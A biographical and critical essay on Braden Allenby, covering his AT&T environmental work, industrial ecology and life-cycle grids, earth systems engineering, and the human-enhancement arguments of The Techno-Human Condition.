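# Braden Allenby: from AT&T industrial ecologist to Arizona State University scholar of emerging technologies

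## Education, law and two decades at AT&T

Braden R. Allenby (born 1950) is an American lawyer and environmental scientist who worked for the telephone company AT&T from 1983 to 2004 and then became a professor of engineering, law and ethics at Arizona State University (ASU). He was an early figure in industrial ecology, the study of how materials and energy flow through industrial systems, and later turned to war, disinformation and artificial intelligence. People who study technology and security read him partly for this range and partly because he spent years at a large company, where he was responsible for how its technology affected people and places.

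His last job at AT&T was vice president for environment, health and safety (EHS). An EHS department does the mostly routine work of keeping a company within the laws on pollution and workplace safety. In a description from after Allenby's time, AT&T said its EHS staff handled permits for tanks and for water and air emissions, kept data on hazardous waste and workplace safety, and carried out more than 1,000 assessments and reviews a year.

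Allenby usually uses "emerging technologies" to mean nanotechnology, biotechnology, information and communication technology, and cognitive science, taken together. "The Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity shapes the planet's main systems. *Braden Allenby*, an author page from Island Press, one of his publishers, gives the everyday example that even what restaurants put on the menu now affects the health of the Earth.

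### Training and government work

Allenby earned a BA in environmental studies at Yale in 1972 and served as an officer in the US Army Corps of Engineers until 1975. He then earned a law degree (1978) and a master's in economics (1979) at the University of Virginia, according to Arizona State University's *Braden Allenby*. He worked as a lawyer for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline fares and routes, and for the Federal Communications Commission. The National Academy of Engineering's *Biographical Data* (1997) also lists some telecommunications consulting. His published biographies don't date this work or name any cases, but it presumably fell between law school and 1983, when AT&T hired him as a telecommunications regulatory attorney.

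A year later he moved to environmental law, where he worked until 1993, first as environmental attorney and then as senior environmental attorney. During those years he also studied environmental sciences at Rutgers University, earning a master's in 1989 and a PhD in 1992. His dissertation, *Design for Environment: Implementing Industrial Ecology*, dealt with how a company might weigh a product's environmental effects while engineers are still designing it. He tested the method on a problem his employer faced.

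### The solder question

Electronics makers used lead solder to fix components to printed wiring boards. Because lead is poisonous, replacing it looked like an obvious improvement, and AT&T had to decide whether to do so. The possible replacements were indium alloys, bismuth alloys, and an epoxy glue that conducts electricity because it contains silver.

In *Integrating Environment and Technology*, Allenby (1994) described how he compared the materials over their life cycles, from mining to disposal. He rated them on four grids: environmental effects, manufacturing, social and political effects, and toxicity and exposure. A plus sign in a cell meant a benefit, and an oval meant a concern. Darker shading marked a more serious concern, and a fuller oval marked more certain evidence. For example, a solvent with weak evidence that it causes cancer would get an oval half filled with black. A summary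 grid then carried forward the most severe concern from each part of the analysis.

The result was that replacing lead solder on any large scale would not be better for the environment. Indium and bismuth occur in very low concentrations in nearly all ores, and world reserves are small (silver has the same problem to a lesser degree). Getting enough of either metal would take a great deal of energy and probably do real damage around the mines. Most companies would have looked for environmental effects in the factory or the customer's home, but these effects would occur elsewhere.

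He also found two questions that he could not settle with his grids. Mining would harm mining communities, some of them outside the United States, while the benefit would go mainly to Americans living near landfills and incinerators. Indium is also so scarce that using it up in televisions might deprive later generations of something they badly need. He thought lead solder was probably a minimal risk in this use, so replacing it would bring "little or no risk reduction" today. He knew of no generally accepted way to resolve either question, but he argued that companies that ignored them would still be answering them by default.

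Allenby himself called the test relatively limited. The ratings were one analyst's judgments, and a summary that keeps only the worst concern will tend to rate a material poorly for a single bad flaw. The conclusion also depends on volume, because scarcity matters much less if only a few specialized products use the metal. Still, the test is a good demonstration that the obvious substitute can be the worse choice, a point Allenby went on making for years.

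Allenby's chapter also covers measures that were AT&T's rather than his own. The company required suppliers by contract to use packaging made without chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and directed those who could not comply to alternatives. It produced a handbook that color-coded common solvents, with benzene red and water green. It also ranked the options for cleaning a part: skipping the step was best, followed by water, then a mix of water and hydrocarbons, with a chlorinated solvent only as a stopgap.

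AT&T's campaign against CFCs began before Allenby was an executive. When the company promised in 1989 to end its CFC emissions by 1994, vice president David Chittick spoke for it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T Pledges to Halt CFC Emissions by ’94*. As an environmental attorney, Allenby may well have worked on the contract clauses, but he did not claim to have done so.

### The Academy, the research post and Livermore

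In 1992 Allenby held the J. Herbert Hollomon Fellowship at the National Academy of Engineering in Washington, which advises the federal government. *The Greening of Industrial Ecosystems* (Allenby and Richards, 1994) dates the fellowship from January to December 1992, while Arizona State University gives 1991–92. During the fellowship, he organized a July 1992 workshop on industrial ecology at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, chaired by Robert Frosch, a former head of research at General Motors. He edited the resulting book with Deanna Richards of the Academy's staff.

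AT&T made him research vice president for technology and environment at its Engineering Research Center in 1994. While in that post, he chaired the American Electronics Association's task force on design for environment, according to the National Academies Press' *Biographical Data*, and co-wrote the first textbook on industrial ecology, published in 1995.

That same year he made the business case to the company's engineers in the *AT&T Technical Journal*. *The Importance of Industrial Ecology and Design for Environment to AT&T* (1995) based the case on the cost of complying with environmental law, customer demands, and access to markets. It argued that environmental matters, once overhead, had become strategic. The article also predicted that the long-term advantage would lie in services that let customers use less material and energy, a prospect that suited a telephone company.

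AT&T applied a grid method of this kind to its products and operations. In *Implementing Industrial Ecology*, Allenby (2000) claimed only that it "laid the groundwork" for better environmental performance, a modest claim that is probably right. The method was not his alone. *Implementing Industrial Ecology* cites papers he wrote with T. E. Graedel, P. R. Comrie and B. F. Dambach, and at AT&T Bell Laboratories Janine Sekutowski ran a group that researched ways to reduce the environmental impact of the company's products and factories. In another company project, AT&T was working out how to measure its environmental costs and use the figures in management decisions, which the US Environmental Protection Agency described in *Green Accounting at AT&T* (1995).

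In 1995 AT&T lent Allenby to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in California, as director for energy and environmental systems. Island Press and the ASU College of Law both have him there until 1997, and AGCI's *Brad Allenby*, a profile from the Aspen Global Change Institute, also makes it two years. Arizona State University lists only 1995 and 1996. (The National Academy of Engineering sent him to the wrong laboratory altogether, Lawrence Berkeley.)

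Little is on record about his daily work at Livermore. The laboratory published *Environmental Threats and National Security*, which he co-edited, and the book is the earliest sign of the interest in security that occupied much of his later career. He also served on the Secretary of Energy's Advisory Board and on a task force about the future of the national laboratories.

### Vice president, and the telework program

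Allenby returned to AT&T in 1997 as EHS vice president and held the job until 2004. The part of his work there documented with the most figures is telework, meaning work from home or elsewhere over a phone or data line. He described the telework program to a House subcommittee on October 28, 1999, and the transcript is in the House Committee on Education and the Workforce's *Telework* (1999).

AT&T then had about 150,000 employees. More than half of its managers teleworked at least one day a month, about a quarter at least one day a week, and 10 percent all the time. Allenby estimated that this saved $25 million a year on real estate. Setting up a teleworker cost AT&T perhaps $1,500 to $6,000, compared with about $10,000 at LexisNexis, whose witness sat on the same panel. He also warned the subcommittee that much of the data on telework was "very soft".

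Allenby did not invent the telework program. AT&T adopted its formal telework policy in 1992, the year he spent at the Academy. In an account of the program for its lawyers' professional association, AT&T (2000) called it a grassroots initiative led by a team from several departments, including property management, information technology, procurement and EHS. Krizov, an executive director in the EHS group, also presented the program to outsiders, in *Telework at AT&T*. As far as anyone can tell, Allenby's part was to speak for the program in public and to press for better data and clearer law.

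His warning about the data holds up when one compares the company's figures for carbon dioxide:

| Year | Commuting avoided | Gasoline saved | Carbon dioxide avoided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | no figure | no figure | 55,000 tons | Allenby's testimony |
| 1999 | 87 million miles | 4.1 million gallons | 41,000 tons | AT&T's account of the program |
| 2000 | 110 million miles | 5.1 million gallons | about 50,000 tons | AT&T's award announcement |

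At the 1999 ratio of miles to tons, the 1998 figure would require about 117 million miles of avoided driving, a third more than AT&T counted in 1999. Allenby had told Congress that participation was flat, so a change of method seems the most likely explanation for the drop. The later figures also roughly match the emissions from the gasoline alone, so they leave out any extra heating and lighting in the teleworkers' homes. The saving was probably real, but smaller and less certain than the round numbers suggest.

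In 2000 the EPA gave AT&T one of that year's 19 Climate Protection Awards for the program (AT&T, 2000). Allenby was the company's spokesman.

AT&T's estimate of the benefit had grown by 2002. From a survey of 1,500 employees, AT&T (2002) valued the extra productivity at $65 million a year and the total benefit, including real estate and staff retention, at more than $100 million. Well over half of the total therefore came from productivity, which was estimated largely from teleworkers' reports about themselves. Employees with a high-speed connection paid for by AT&T reported about one more productive hour for each day at home. The connection may have made them more productive, or AT&T may have paid for connections for people who already worked well from home. AT&T also had a stake in the answer, because slow home data service was the main obstacle to telework in its surveys and the company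 was by then the largest cable operator in the country.

Allenby's answers on labor law have held up better than the statistics. He told the subcommittee that American labor law came from a time when most work was manufacturing and the line between work and home was clear. Telework raised the questions of whether workers' compensation applies to an employee hurt while mowing the lawn during agreed working hours, whether safety inspectors should be able to enter a private house, and how to count overtime. He asked Congress for "innovation, not regulation", as one would expect from an AT&T vice president, but he also said that telework could become exploitative and that workers might need protection. He worried about the people, "the 90 percent, say", who could not thrive by selling their skills piecemeal to several firms over the internet. He proposed starting with talks that included the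 unions, since nobody knew what work would look like in ten years.

He brought the same caution to environmental policy. In *Technology and Environmentalism*, a column published while he was EHS vice president, Allenby (2000) proposed that anyone who urges a fundamental change of technology should first at least try to find out what the change will do in the real world. He applied this rule to genetically modified crops, government support for biomass plantations (which might disturb the nitrogen cycle) and campaigners who want to ban an industrial material without asking what will replace it.

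This rule generalizes the lesson of the solder test, which is good evidence for it. The rule is also convenient for manufacturers. People have known since Roman times that lead is poisonous, yet in the same test Allenby had found considerable uncertainty about its effects on living things other than mammals. If the evidence on lead was still incomplete, a company that wanted to delay a ban could always ask for another study of the substitute. His wording partly guards against this, because he asked people to "at least try" and did not demand proof. He also meant the rule to bind companies and governments as much as campaigners. He did not say how much trying is enough or who decides.

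While working at AT&T, Allenby also taught at Yale, Columbia, the University of Virginia and Princeton Theological Seminary. In 2004 he left AT&T for a full-time post at Arizona State University.

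## Industrial ecology and earth systems engineering

The solder test applied the general method of industrial ecology on a small scale. An analyst picks a product and traces its materials and energy from the mine to the dump, noting what goes in at each stage, what leaves as waste and where serious harm occurs. Designers then change the product, for example by choosing a different metal, cutting the power it draws, or making a case that comes apart for recycling. Allenby's dissertation was about this redesign step, called design for environment.

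Some waste will remain, so industrial ecologists also look for a neighbor who can use it. In *Defining the Environmentally Responsible Facility*, Allenby and Graedel describe an AT&T factory in Columbus, Ohio, about a kilometer from a landfill. Rotting garbage gives off methane, a greenhouse gas. AT&T bought the gas and piped it to the factory boiler, where it supplied up to a quarter of the energy for manufacturing. At Kalundborg in Denmark, a power station, a refinery, a drug plant and a wallboard factory exchanged steam, gas, cooling water and gypsum. The companies did this to get cheaper materials or lower disposal costs, not because a law required it. Allenby and Graedel called Kalundborg "still unique" after ten years of effort, which suggests the arrangement is hard to copy.

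All of these ideas began with people other than Allenby. Soviet planners promoted "waste-free technology" in the last decades of the Soviet Union. In 1989 the physicist Robert Ayres described what he called industrial metabolism. That year Robert Frosch and Nicholas Gallopoulos of General Motors asked in *Scientific American* why industry could not work like an ecosystem, where one species lives on another's waste.

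Allenby contributed mostly by turning the idea into something companies could use and universities could teach. The book from his Woods Hole workshop helped, as did *Industrial Ecology*, the 1995 textbook he wrote with Thomas Graedel of AT&T Bell Laboratories. The textbook's definition, which Chalmers' *Industrial Ecology* reproduces, covers the whole cycle from raw material to disposal, and the things to optimize include capital as well as resources and energy. By 2006 Allenby was president of the International Society for Industrial Ecology.

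### Scoring a car

A full life-cycle assessment tries to measure every input and emission, which can take months for a complicated product. AT&T's abridged version took about two days for a typical product and a week for a factory, according to P2 InfoHouse's *Abridged LCA Matrix*. Graedel, Allenby and P. R. Comrie published the method in 1995.

The method uses a grid with five rows for the stages of a product's life and five columns for environmental concerns. An assessor works through a checklist and gives each of the 25 cells a score from 0 (the highest impact) to 4 (the lowest). The rating is the sum of the cells, so a perfect product gets 100. For example, the cell for materials used in manufacturing gets a 0 if the factory uses a large amount of a scarce, toxic or radioactive material when alternatives exist. It gets a 4 if the factory reuses all its materials and needs very little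 new input.

*Introduction to Life Cycle Assessment (LCA)* (Gutowski, 2014) reproduces scores that Graedel published in 1998 for typical American cars of the 1950s and 1990s. Each cell below lists the 1950s score first.

| Life stage | Materials | Energy | Solid waste | Liquid waste | Gases | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before manufacture | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 12 → 15 |
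| Manufacture | 0 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 6 → 14 |
| Delivery | 3 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 14 → 16 |
| Use | 1 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 2 | 3 → 10 |
| Refurbishment, recycling, disposal | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| Total | 9 → 13 | 7 → 12 | 11 → 14 | 13 → 16 | 6 → 13 | 46 → 68 |

The factory improved most, by eight points. The 1950s plant used chlorinated solvents and cyanide, and by the 1990s the main complaint about materials was waste from lead solder. Driving the car is still the worst stage, so a designer should look there next.

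The weak point is that every cell counts the same. Gutowski also gives energy figures for a typical 1990s sedan: 973 gigajoules over its life, of which producing the materials and building the car took about 134. Roughly 86 percent of the energy therefore went in after the car was built, mostly as fuel, yet the grid gives delivery and use 20 points each. Suppose one weights the energy column by these shares and counts everything after the factory as use. The 1950s car then falls from 35 percent of the available energy points to about 6 percent, and the 1990s car from 60 to 52. (This is only a rough illustration, since the shares come from the later car.)

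Allenby and Graedel knew about this and suggested weights as an option, but warned that weights would complicate the method. They argued that nobody can quantify the trade-off between a possible cancer risk and a possible loss of species, but that companies will not adopt a method without numbers. They therefore offered rough numbers and relied on expert judgment. They thought a quick assessment would find "perhaps 80 or 90 percent" of the useful changes to a facility, but reported no test of that estimate.

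Gutowski thinks the method may be too subjective. P2 InfoHouse reports that AT&T found only slight differences between the scores of different groups of assessors, but assessors can agree and still be wrong. The grid also leaves out cost, although the textbook definition includes capital. It is probably best for finding the worst cells in one product, and much less reliable for ranking two products a few points apart.

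### Science or advocacy

Allenby wanted industrial ecology to stay objective. In a column written during his AT&T years, he warned that when environmental scientists become advocates, the public may come to see their work as one more power play by a special interest. A company that dislikes a finding can then dismiss it as politics. He also had a practical concern that the term "industrial ecology" would become so broad that it meant nothing.

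In *Industrial Ecology as a Cultural Phenomenon* (2000), Boons and Roome responded to another of Allenby's columns. They argued that any decision about what belongs in a field rests on values, even the decision to exclude values, so researchers should state theirs and let others dispute them. They also thought his position would cut the study of industrial ecology off from its practice, when each could learn from the other. In 2004 another critic, H. N. Opoku, accused him of believing that science is free of values and of favoring technological determinism, the view that technology drives society rather than the reverse.

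Allenby (2006), in *The ontologies of industrial ecology?*, said he was "somewhat bemused" by Opoku's charge. He had used "bad science" to mean fraud, or putting one's beliefs in place of the data, not science whose politics he disliked. He argued that designing a cleaner product did not commit anyone to the view that technology is independent of culture, and he thought most working engineers knew from experience that this view was wrong.

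He also conceded that values affect who becomes a scientist and what they study. An industrial ecologist, he wrote, is more likely to trace chlorine than construction gravel. Values also affect how far a study extends. A study of New York City's arrest rate covers the area within the city's legal boundaries, but a study of its water supply covers at least a third of the state. Once researchers have chosen a question, however, there are objective standards that bar them from inventing data or leaving out results that don't fit.

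His gravel example is better than he suggested. He and Graedel had reported that construction accounted for about 70 percent of the materials the United States used in 1990, so anyone who followed the largest flow would start there. There are good reasons to study chlorine instead, but they depend on a judgment about which harms matter, as Boons and Roome had argued.

In his 2006 paper, Allenby went further than they had asked. He argued that industrial ecology contains several "ontologies", or sets of assumptions about reality, that contradict one another, and that the field should keep them all because no single one can capture an industrial economy. All that remained of his original position was the tactical question of how much activism researchers can mix with their research, and how much credibility they lose by doing so. He quoted an EPA official and an outside observer who worried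 about politics tainting research, but their worries are weak evidence that advocacy makes people discount the results.

### From products to regions and cycles

The grid compares products and factories one at a time, but by the late 1990s Allenby had come to think that their combined effect was the larger problem. Even if every car scored 100, the grid could not be used to decide how many people should live on Florida's coast or where the state's water should go.

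*Earth Systems Engineering* (Allenby, 1998; sometimes cited as 1999) argued that human activity increasingly dominates the planet's major natural systems. People had unintentionally changed the nitrogen and carbon cycles and spread heavy metals. Reducing such unintended effects would require the ability to deliberately engineer and manage linked human and natural systems. Allenby soon renamed the approach earth systems engineering and management (ESEM).

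Allenby (2004) reported in *Engineering and Ethics for an Anthropogenic Planet* that people withdrew about 110 cubic kilometers of fresh water in 1700 and 5,190 in 2000, and that they now move about as much soil and rock as wind, water, glaciers and volcanoes do. These figures are strong evidence that people are changing earth systems, but they don't show that people can manage them.

Climate policy was his first big target. In 2000 he called the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emissions limits for developed countries, "fundamentally flawed", according to The Environmental Forum's *Could Giving Up On Pristine Nature Be A Positive Step?* (2004). He saw it as an end-of-pipe rule, which restricts emissions without changing the larger system that produces them. Allenby (2001) wanted more work on new technology and more research on the social and cultural side of climate change. The end-of-pipe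 label was a little unfair, since the treaty capped national totals and let countries choose how to meet them. His better point was that negotiators who set limits on carbon are also deciding how economies may develop, whether or not they say so.

Engineers took an early interest in earth systems engineering. The National Academy of Engineering made it the subject of the public symposium at its 2000 annual meeting.

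Allenby later made the same criticism of industrial ecology itself. Allenby (2009), in *The Industrial Ecology of Emerging Technologies*, argued that counting materials and energy was useful but "of increasingly limited relevance". His main example was the railroad. A life-cycle grid for a locomotive would have covered coal, iron and smoke, but not how railroads changed timekeeping, management and finance. London's clocks had run 14 minutes ahead of Bridgwater's, and Pittsburgh at one point had six different railroad times. Trains needed a common time, and railroad companies needed professional managers and far more capital than any factory owner could supply.

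### The principles

Allenby published several lists of rules for ESEM: in a 2000 paper for an engineering journal, in his book *Reconstructing Earth* (2005), in a 2007 article that he called a manifesto, and in a 2012 textbook. Roberts (2011), in *Summary of Allenby's ESEM Principles*, set them side by side and counted at least 16. The most important are these:

- Intervene only when necessary, and no more than necessary.
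- Evaluate a major change of technology before encouraging it, the rule from his AT&T years.
- Draw a project's boundaries around real connections, and not around an academic discipline or an ideology.
- Distinguish technical engineering from social engineering, meaning efforts to change people's values or behavior. A project may need both.
- Govern in a way that is democratic, transparent and accountable.
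- Choose numerical measures of progress at the start, along with warning signs of trouble.
- Prefer small, reversible changes to large, permanent ones.
- Aim for resilience as well as redundancy. (A spare pump is redundancy. A town that can cope when all the pumps fail is resilient.)

Roberts thought the ideas had not changed much over the decade, but the rule about new technology did change. In 2000 Allenby wrote that people should evaluate major shifts in advance. In 2005 he wrote that they should explore them "to the extent possible", and in 2007 that they should develop the ability to model them. By 2012 he was again writing that people should evaluate them.

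He had reason to hesitate, because he also wrote in the 2009 paper that projecting the effects of a technology system before people adopt it is "probably impossible". If so, it is hard to see what an evaluation could establish. On the most charitable reading, he wanted people to work through several possible futures without assuming any of them would happen, and he did ask readers to treat talk of future technology as scenarios. That advice is sensible, but it gives a regulator much less guidance than the 2000 version seemed to offer.

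### The Everglades

Allenby's favorite case was the Everglades, a marsh in southern Florida. For about a century, engineers had built canals and levees that diverted its water to benefit farms and towns. Wading bird populations fell by 90 percent or more. The Army Corps of Engineers later drew up a restoration plan centered on correcting the water flow.

Allenby (2001) considered the marsh together with the offshore coral reefs, the coast's growing population, and farming, which depends on subsidies and politics. A study of only the plants and birds would miss the sugar industry's money, which helps determine where the water goes. Allenby thought there was no pristine state to return to, so the useful question was "What kind of world do we want?" Protecting the birds would then mean naming their survival as a goal, planning for it, and weighing it openly against other goals.

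The work also has no end date. The designer of a toaster can assume that people's values will stay much the same until the job is done, but a project like the Everglades lasts long enough for them to change. Americans once saw swamps as useless sources of disease and could believe they were doing good by draining them, but their descendants pay to protect the same land as wetlands. Allenby concluded that the engineers would have to keep adjusting both the water and the project's aims, in what he called a dialogue with the system, though he added that "no one knows how to do it".

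### How much can anyone know, and who decides?

*The Environmental Forum* published three replies to Allenby's case in 2004. William Eichbaum of the World Wildlife Fund argued that an engineered world would be fragile and cost too much. People would have to subsidize or replace many of the services nature provides, which one estimate valued at $33 trillion a year in total. He called this several times the value of the world's economies, but the estimate itself put it at a little under twice. His better argument was that managers can only run what they understand, so they would end up with simpler natural systems, which recover less well from disasters.

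David Rejeski of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars replied that people had been engineering the earth for more than a century, with almost no public debate about when or whether to do it. He expected future efforts to involve more powerful tools and similarly little debate, and he asked for humility.

Allenby had answered much of the charge of overconfidence in advance. He warned in his 1998 paper that "premature attempts to engineer fundamental natural systems should be discouraged", and he states in his lists of principles that nobody can centrally control a complex system. In a later talk, *Earth Systems Engineering and Management*, he cautioned against assuming that "we have a reasonable handle" on the future. The name he chose works against him, however, because "engineering" and "management" both suggest control.

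His main reply was that people alter nature even when they refuse to manage it. He wrote that they have long been doing ESEM unintentionally, and that "the only question is whether we will assume the ethical responsibility". This is convincing in the Everglades, where somebody has to decide how far to open the water gates, and leaving them as they are is also a decision.

Eichbaum rejected that choice. He proposed managing human behavior instead, so that people do less damage and natural systems can function on their own. This seems right for places that still function without much help, and the two men mostly disagreed about how many of those are left. His proposal is also closer to ESEM than either man acknowledged, since Allenby's first principle is to intervene as little as possible and another is that projects may need to change behavior.

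René Castro Salazar, a former environment minister of Costa Rica, objected that ESEM is a "weak" form of sustainable development. In economics this usually means that man-made wealth can make up for lost nature, whereas "strong" sustainability requires keeping nature itself. He has a point, because if protecting the birds is one goal among several, the other goals can override it. Allenby's preference for reversible changes gives the birds some protection, since extinction is permanent, but he qualified it with "whenever possible". None of his principles sets a minimum amount of nature that must be preserved.

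Rejeski also asked who is responsible for dealing with ethical problems before a technology spreads, and who wants that responsibility. Allenby answered that the people who design part of a system share responsibility for the whole. An engineer who designs a bad internet router is personally to blame for the router, but not for the internet's effects on society. Companies, governments and professional bodies would have to take on most of that larger responsibility. Allenby thought everyone affected should have a say at every stage, under democratic government.

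This is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't settle whose view prevails when those people disagree. There is also no democratic government for the carbon cycle. An encyclopedia entry, *Earth Systems Engineering and Management*, concedes that the institutions needed to understand and manage such systems do not yet exist. By 2009 Allenby worried that rapid technological change might provoke so much opposition in democracies that autocratic countries would gain the advantage. He called this a "reasonably probable scenario", though not a prediction. If he was right, democracies could be the least able to keep up, even though he thought only democratic government was workable for ESEM.

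### Infrastructure

Allenby's later work with Mikhail Chester, a civil engineer at ASU, applies these ideas to roads, pipes and power grids. In *Infrastructure in the Anthropocene* (2021), Chester and Allenby argue that engineers designed these systems for a more stable climate and slower technological change. They call for infrastructure that operators can adapt as conditions shift, which extends the ESEM preference for resilience and reversible choices.

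The objections have less force at this scale. A water utility has a board, customers and usually a regulator, which gives at least a first answer to who decides. Engineers also know far more about pipes than about the nitrogen cycle. Reversibility is harder to achieve, because a city cannot rebuild its drains whenever the rainfall forecast changes. ASU, where Allenby had earlier founded a center for ESEM, reported a second edition of the book in June 2025.

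## Arizona State University and The Techno-Human Condition

Allenby's job at ASU combined fields he had mostly worked in separately. He is a professor of civil, environmental and sustainable engineering and of law, and holds the Lincoln professorship in engineering and ethics. The combination suited him because he had concluded that choosing a solder also meant deciding which communities would live beside the mine.

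He founded the university's Center for Earth Systems Engineering and Management to develop ESEM. Arizona State University says the center's founding question was how people who already shape the whole world without knowing it could learn to do so responsibly. The center later became the Metis Center for Infrastructure and Sustainable Engineering, which focuses on how engineers design infrastructure and how universities train them. Mikhail Chester, Allenby's co-author on infrastructure, directs the center, and its *Collaborators* page lists Allenby in management.

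Allenby has been a Batten Fellow at the University of Virginia's business school, a Templeton Fellow (2008–2010) and the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Fellow (2009–2010). He is also a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Allenby was still on the faculty in 2026. His Arizona State University profile lists him as Lincoln Professor, President's Professor and professor of law, and shows him teaching courses on earth systems engineering in the spring and supervising research and theses in the fall. Parts of the profile are old (its "latest books" date from 2010 and 2011), but the course list is current. The engineering school's page also did not indicate emeritus status in July 2026.

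### Three ways to look at an airplane

From 2006 to 2011 the Metanexus Institute funded an ASU project on transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz both took part. Sarewitz had worked on research policy for the House science committee and co-founded ASU's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO). The project supported their book, *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011), according to ASU News' *Book explores human-technology co-evolution*. The book grew out of what the two called a "several-year running argument".

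People already replace worn-out hips and take drugs to help them concentrate. Allenby and Sarewitz were less interested in any one of these technologies than in why the public argument about them goes so badly. They thought people were confusing three levels of looking at the same technology, and they used air travel as one example of how the levels differ.

At Level I, the airplane is a tool that gets passengers to another city quickly and hardly ever crashes, and everyone can tell whether it has worked.

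At Level II, the airplane is part of a wider technical and social system that includes security lines, baggage handling, weather delays and overbooking. A student essay from Colby College highlights the book's best point here, that airplanes fly at much the same speed every time but total travel time varies widely, which a better airplane would not fix.

At Level III, air travel changes society and the planet. Allenby and Sarewitz link it to the growth of mass-market consumer capitalism and consumer credit. They call what changes at this level Earth systems, or "complex, constantly changing and adapting systems in which human, built, and natural elements interact". The resulting behavior is hard to notice, let alone manage. They also apply the levels to the railroad. A review in The Humanist, also titled *The Techno-Human Condition*, repeats one of their Level III effects, that trains let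 a small country like Prussia mass enough troops to defeat its enemies.

The borders between the levels are vague. Christina Bieber Lake, a professor of English at Wheaton College, summarizes the book in *Humanity+* (2013) and puts the spread of SARS by air passengers at Level II. The Colby student, working from the same book, puts the spread of AIDS and MERS at Level III. Roberts says that Allenby and Sarewitz make no apology for "fuzzy boundaries and some unavoidable arbitrariness". The vagueness does little harm if the levels are a reminder to look beyond the machine, but it would matter more if someone used them to decide which effects a regulator should count.

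### The dispute over human enhancement

Vaccines against polio and smallpox are the book's model of a Level I success. They stopped the diseases better than any other method. Allenby and Sarewitz think transhumanists generalize too far from such successes, reasoning that if a drug makes one person think faster, giving it to everyone will make society wiser. They call this a category mistake because it draws a conclusion about a whole society from evidence about a tool. Another of their examples is the idea that parents could end racial discrimination by selecting their children's genes until racial differences disappeared. That would do nothing about the reasons people discriminate, and it would have other, unforeseeable effects.

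They also argue that enhancement by individuals "does not aggregate well". Allenby explained one reason in September 2011, in a *Slate* debate on enhancement with Kyle Munkittrick, a transhumanist writer, and Nicholas Agar, who had written a book against radical enhancement. In *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* (2011), Allenby imagined staying unenhanced while others took an enhancement drug. If one other person took it, Allenby would still be normal. If 25 percent of people did, he could still compete, but at 75 percent he would be "the new subnormal". Each person's seemingly free choice therefore puts pressure on everyone else.

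The example is strongest for exams and job interviews, where one person's gain is another's loss. It is weaker for medical research, because a sharper researcher might find a cure that also helps people who never take the enhancement drug. The overall effect of enhancement could be good in some activities and bad in others, a less sweeping conclusion than the book's.

According to Allenby and Sarewitz, opponents of enhancement make the same mistake. They want society to refuse these technologies to protect human dignity or human nature, which assumes that someone can foresee and control the result. In *We've made a world we cannot control* (2011), a summary of the book for *New Scientist*, Allenby and Sarewitz added that pessimists forget that technologies become popular because they work. The book argues that economic efficiency and competition for military and cultural dominance will drive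 the changes, whatever anyone decides about the good life.

Lake agreed with much of this but thought the book turned its opponents into straw men. Many people who urge restraint don't believe that technology must never touch human nature. She also rejected the book's claim that the arguments of thinkers such as Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, are "all Level II, all the time". Her objection seems right. Someone can oppose a drug simply because its effects are uncertain and hard to undo, and that is close to the authors' own view.

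The Humanist's reviewer, who sympathized with transhumanists, made a similar complaint, that transhumanists already know enhancement will have unforeseen consequences and already hold the conversations the book calls for, but gave no example. In his opening contribution to the debate, quoted in Reason's *Debating Extreme Human Enhancement Over at Slate Magazine*, Munkittrick asked whether people would want enhancement and whether they should. His short answer was "Yes, absolutely", because people want to transcend their biological limits. That is mostly a claim about what individuals want, so it gives Allenby and Sarewitz some support, but one opening answer is weak evidence about a whole movement.

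### Would a ban work?

Allenby also argued in the debate that societies may not be able to stop enhancement even if they want to. Universities were failing to control the use of prescription drugs as study aids. When the federal government limited stem cell research, states started their own programs and leading scientists moved abroad. He also cited Japan, which gave up gunpowder and then could not resist American warships in 1853. If the United States and Europe refuse an enhancement on ethical grounds, he asked, why would their competitors refuse it too?

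Restraint failed in all these cases, but it worked with CFCs. Governments agreed to phase them out, industry largely stopped making them, and AT&T took part in the effort. Allenby could fairly answer that CFCs had substitutes and that no country needed them to win a war. His argument would then apply only to technologies that give a country power over its rivals, which doesn't include every pill or implant.

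This argument also fits awkwardly with the rest of his position. In his 2009 paper on emerging technologies, Allenby wrote that a culture that resists new technology will, other things being equal, end up under the power of one that welcomes it. This is a forecast about how technology will change whole societies, and he called such forecasts probably impossible in the same paper. By 2011 he wrote, more cautiously, that refusing an enhancement "may" weaken a society.

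He also had a moral objection to bans, which he called "temporal imperialism". If someone early in the Enlightenment had thought medicine an atheist plot and managed to stop it, people today would be living with that person's ethics. Allenby concluded that the present generation should be humble about freezing its values in place. But a generation that adopts an enhancement it cannot reverse also decides for its descendants, so the argument supports caution about enhancing people as much as caution about forbidding enhancement.

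### What they recommend

The book ends with 11 recommendations, which Roberts set beside the ESEM principles. Some are about attitude. People should stop looking for final solutions, question every prediction, and not confuse economic efficiency with what is good for society as a whole. Others are about how to make decisions. Governments and companies should try out several scenarios, keep many options available, and bring in people with different worldviews, because "pluralism is smarter than expertise". They should also welcome productive conflict, keep learning, and follow the old ESEM rule of evaluating new technology in advance.

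The most practical advice is to make smaller decisions more often, and to "intervene early and often". This is consistent with the ESEM rule of intervening only when necessary if the interventions are small, because a government that adjusts a policy every year should have less need for one enormous correction later.

Allenby and Sarewitz pointed to people who already work like this. Farmers hedge against uncertain weather, aircraft carrier crews build constant learning into their operations, and some companies plan for several possible markets. The two men didn't think their advice required radical new institutions, because democracies exist partly to handle uncertainty and disagreement.

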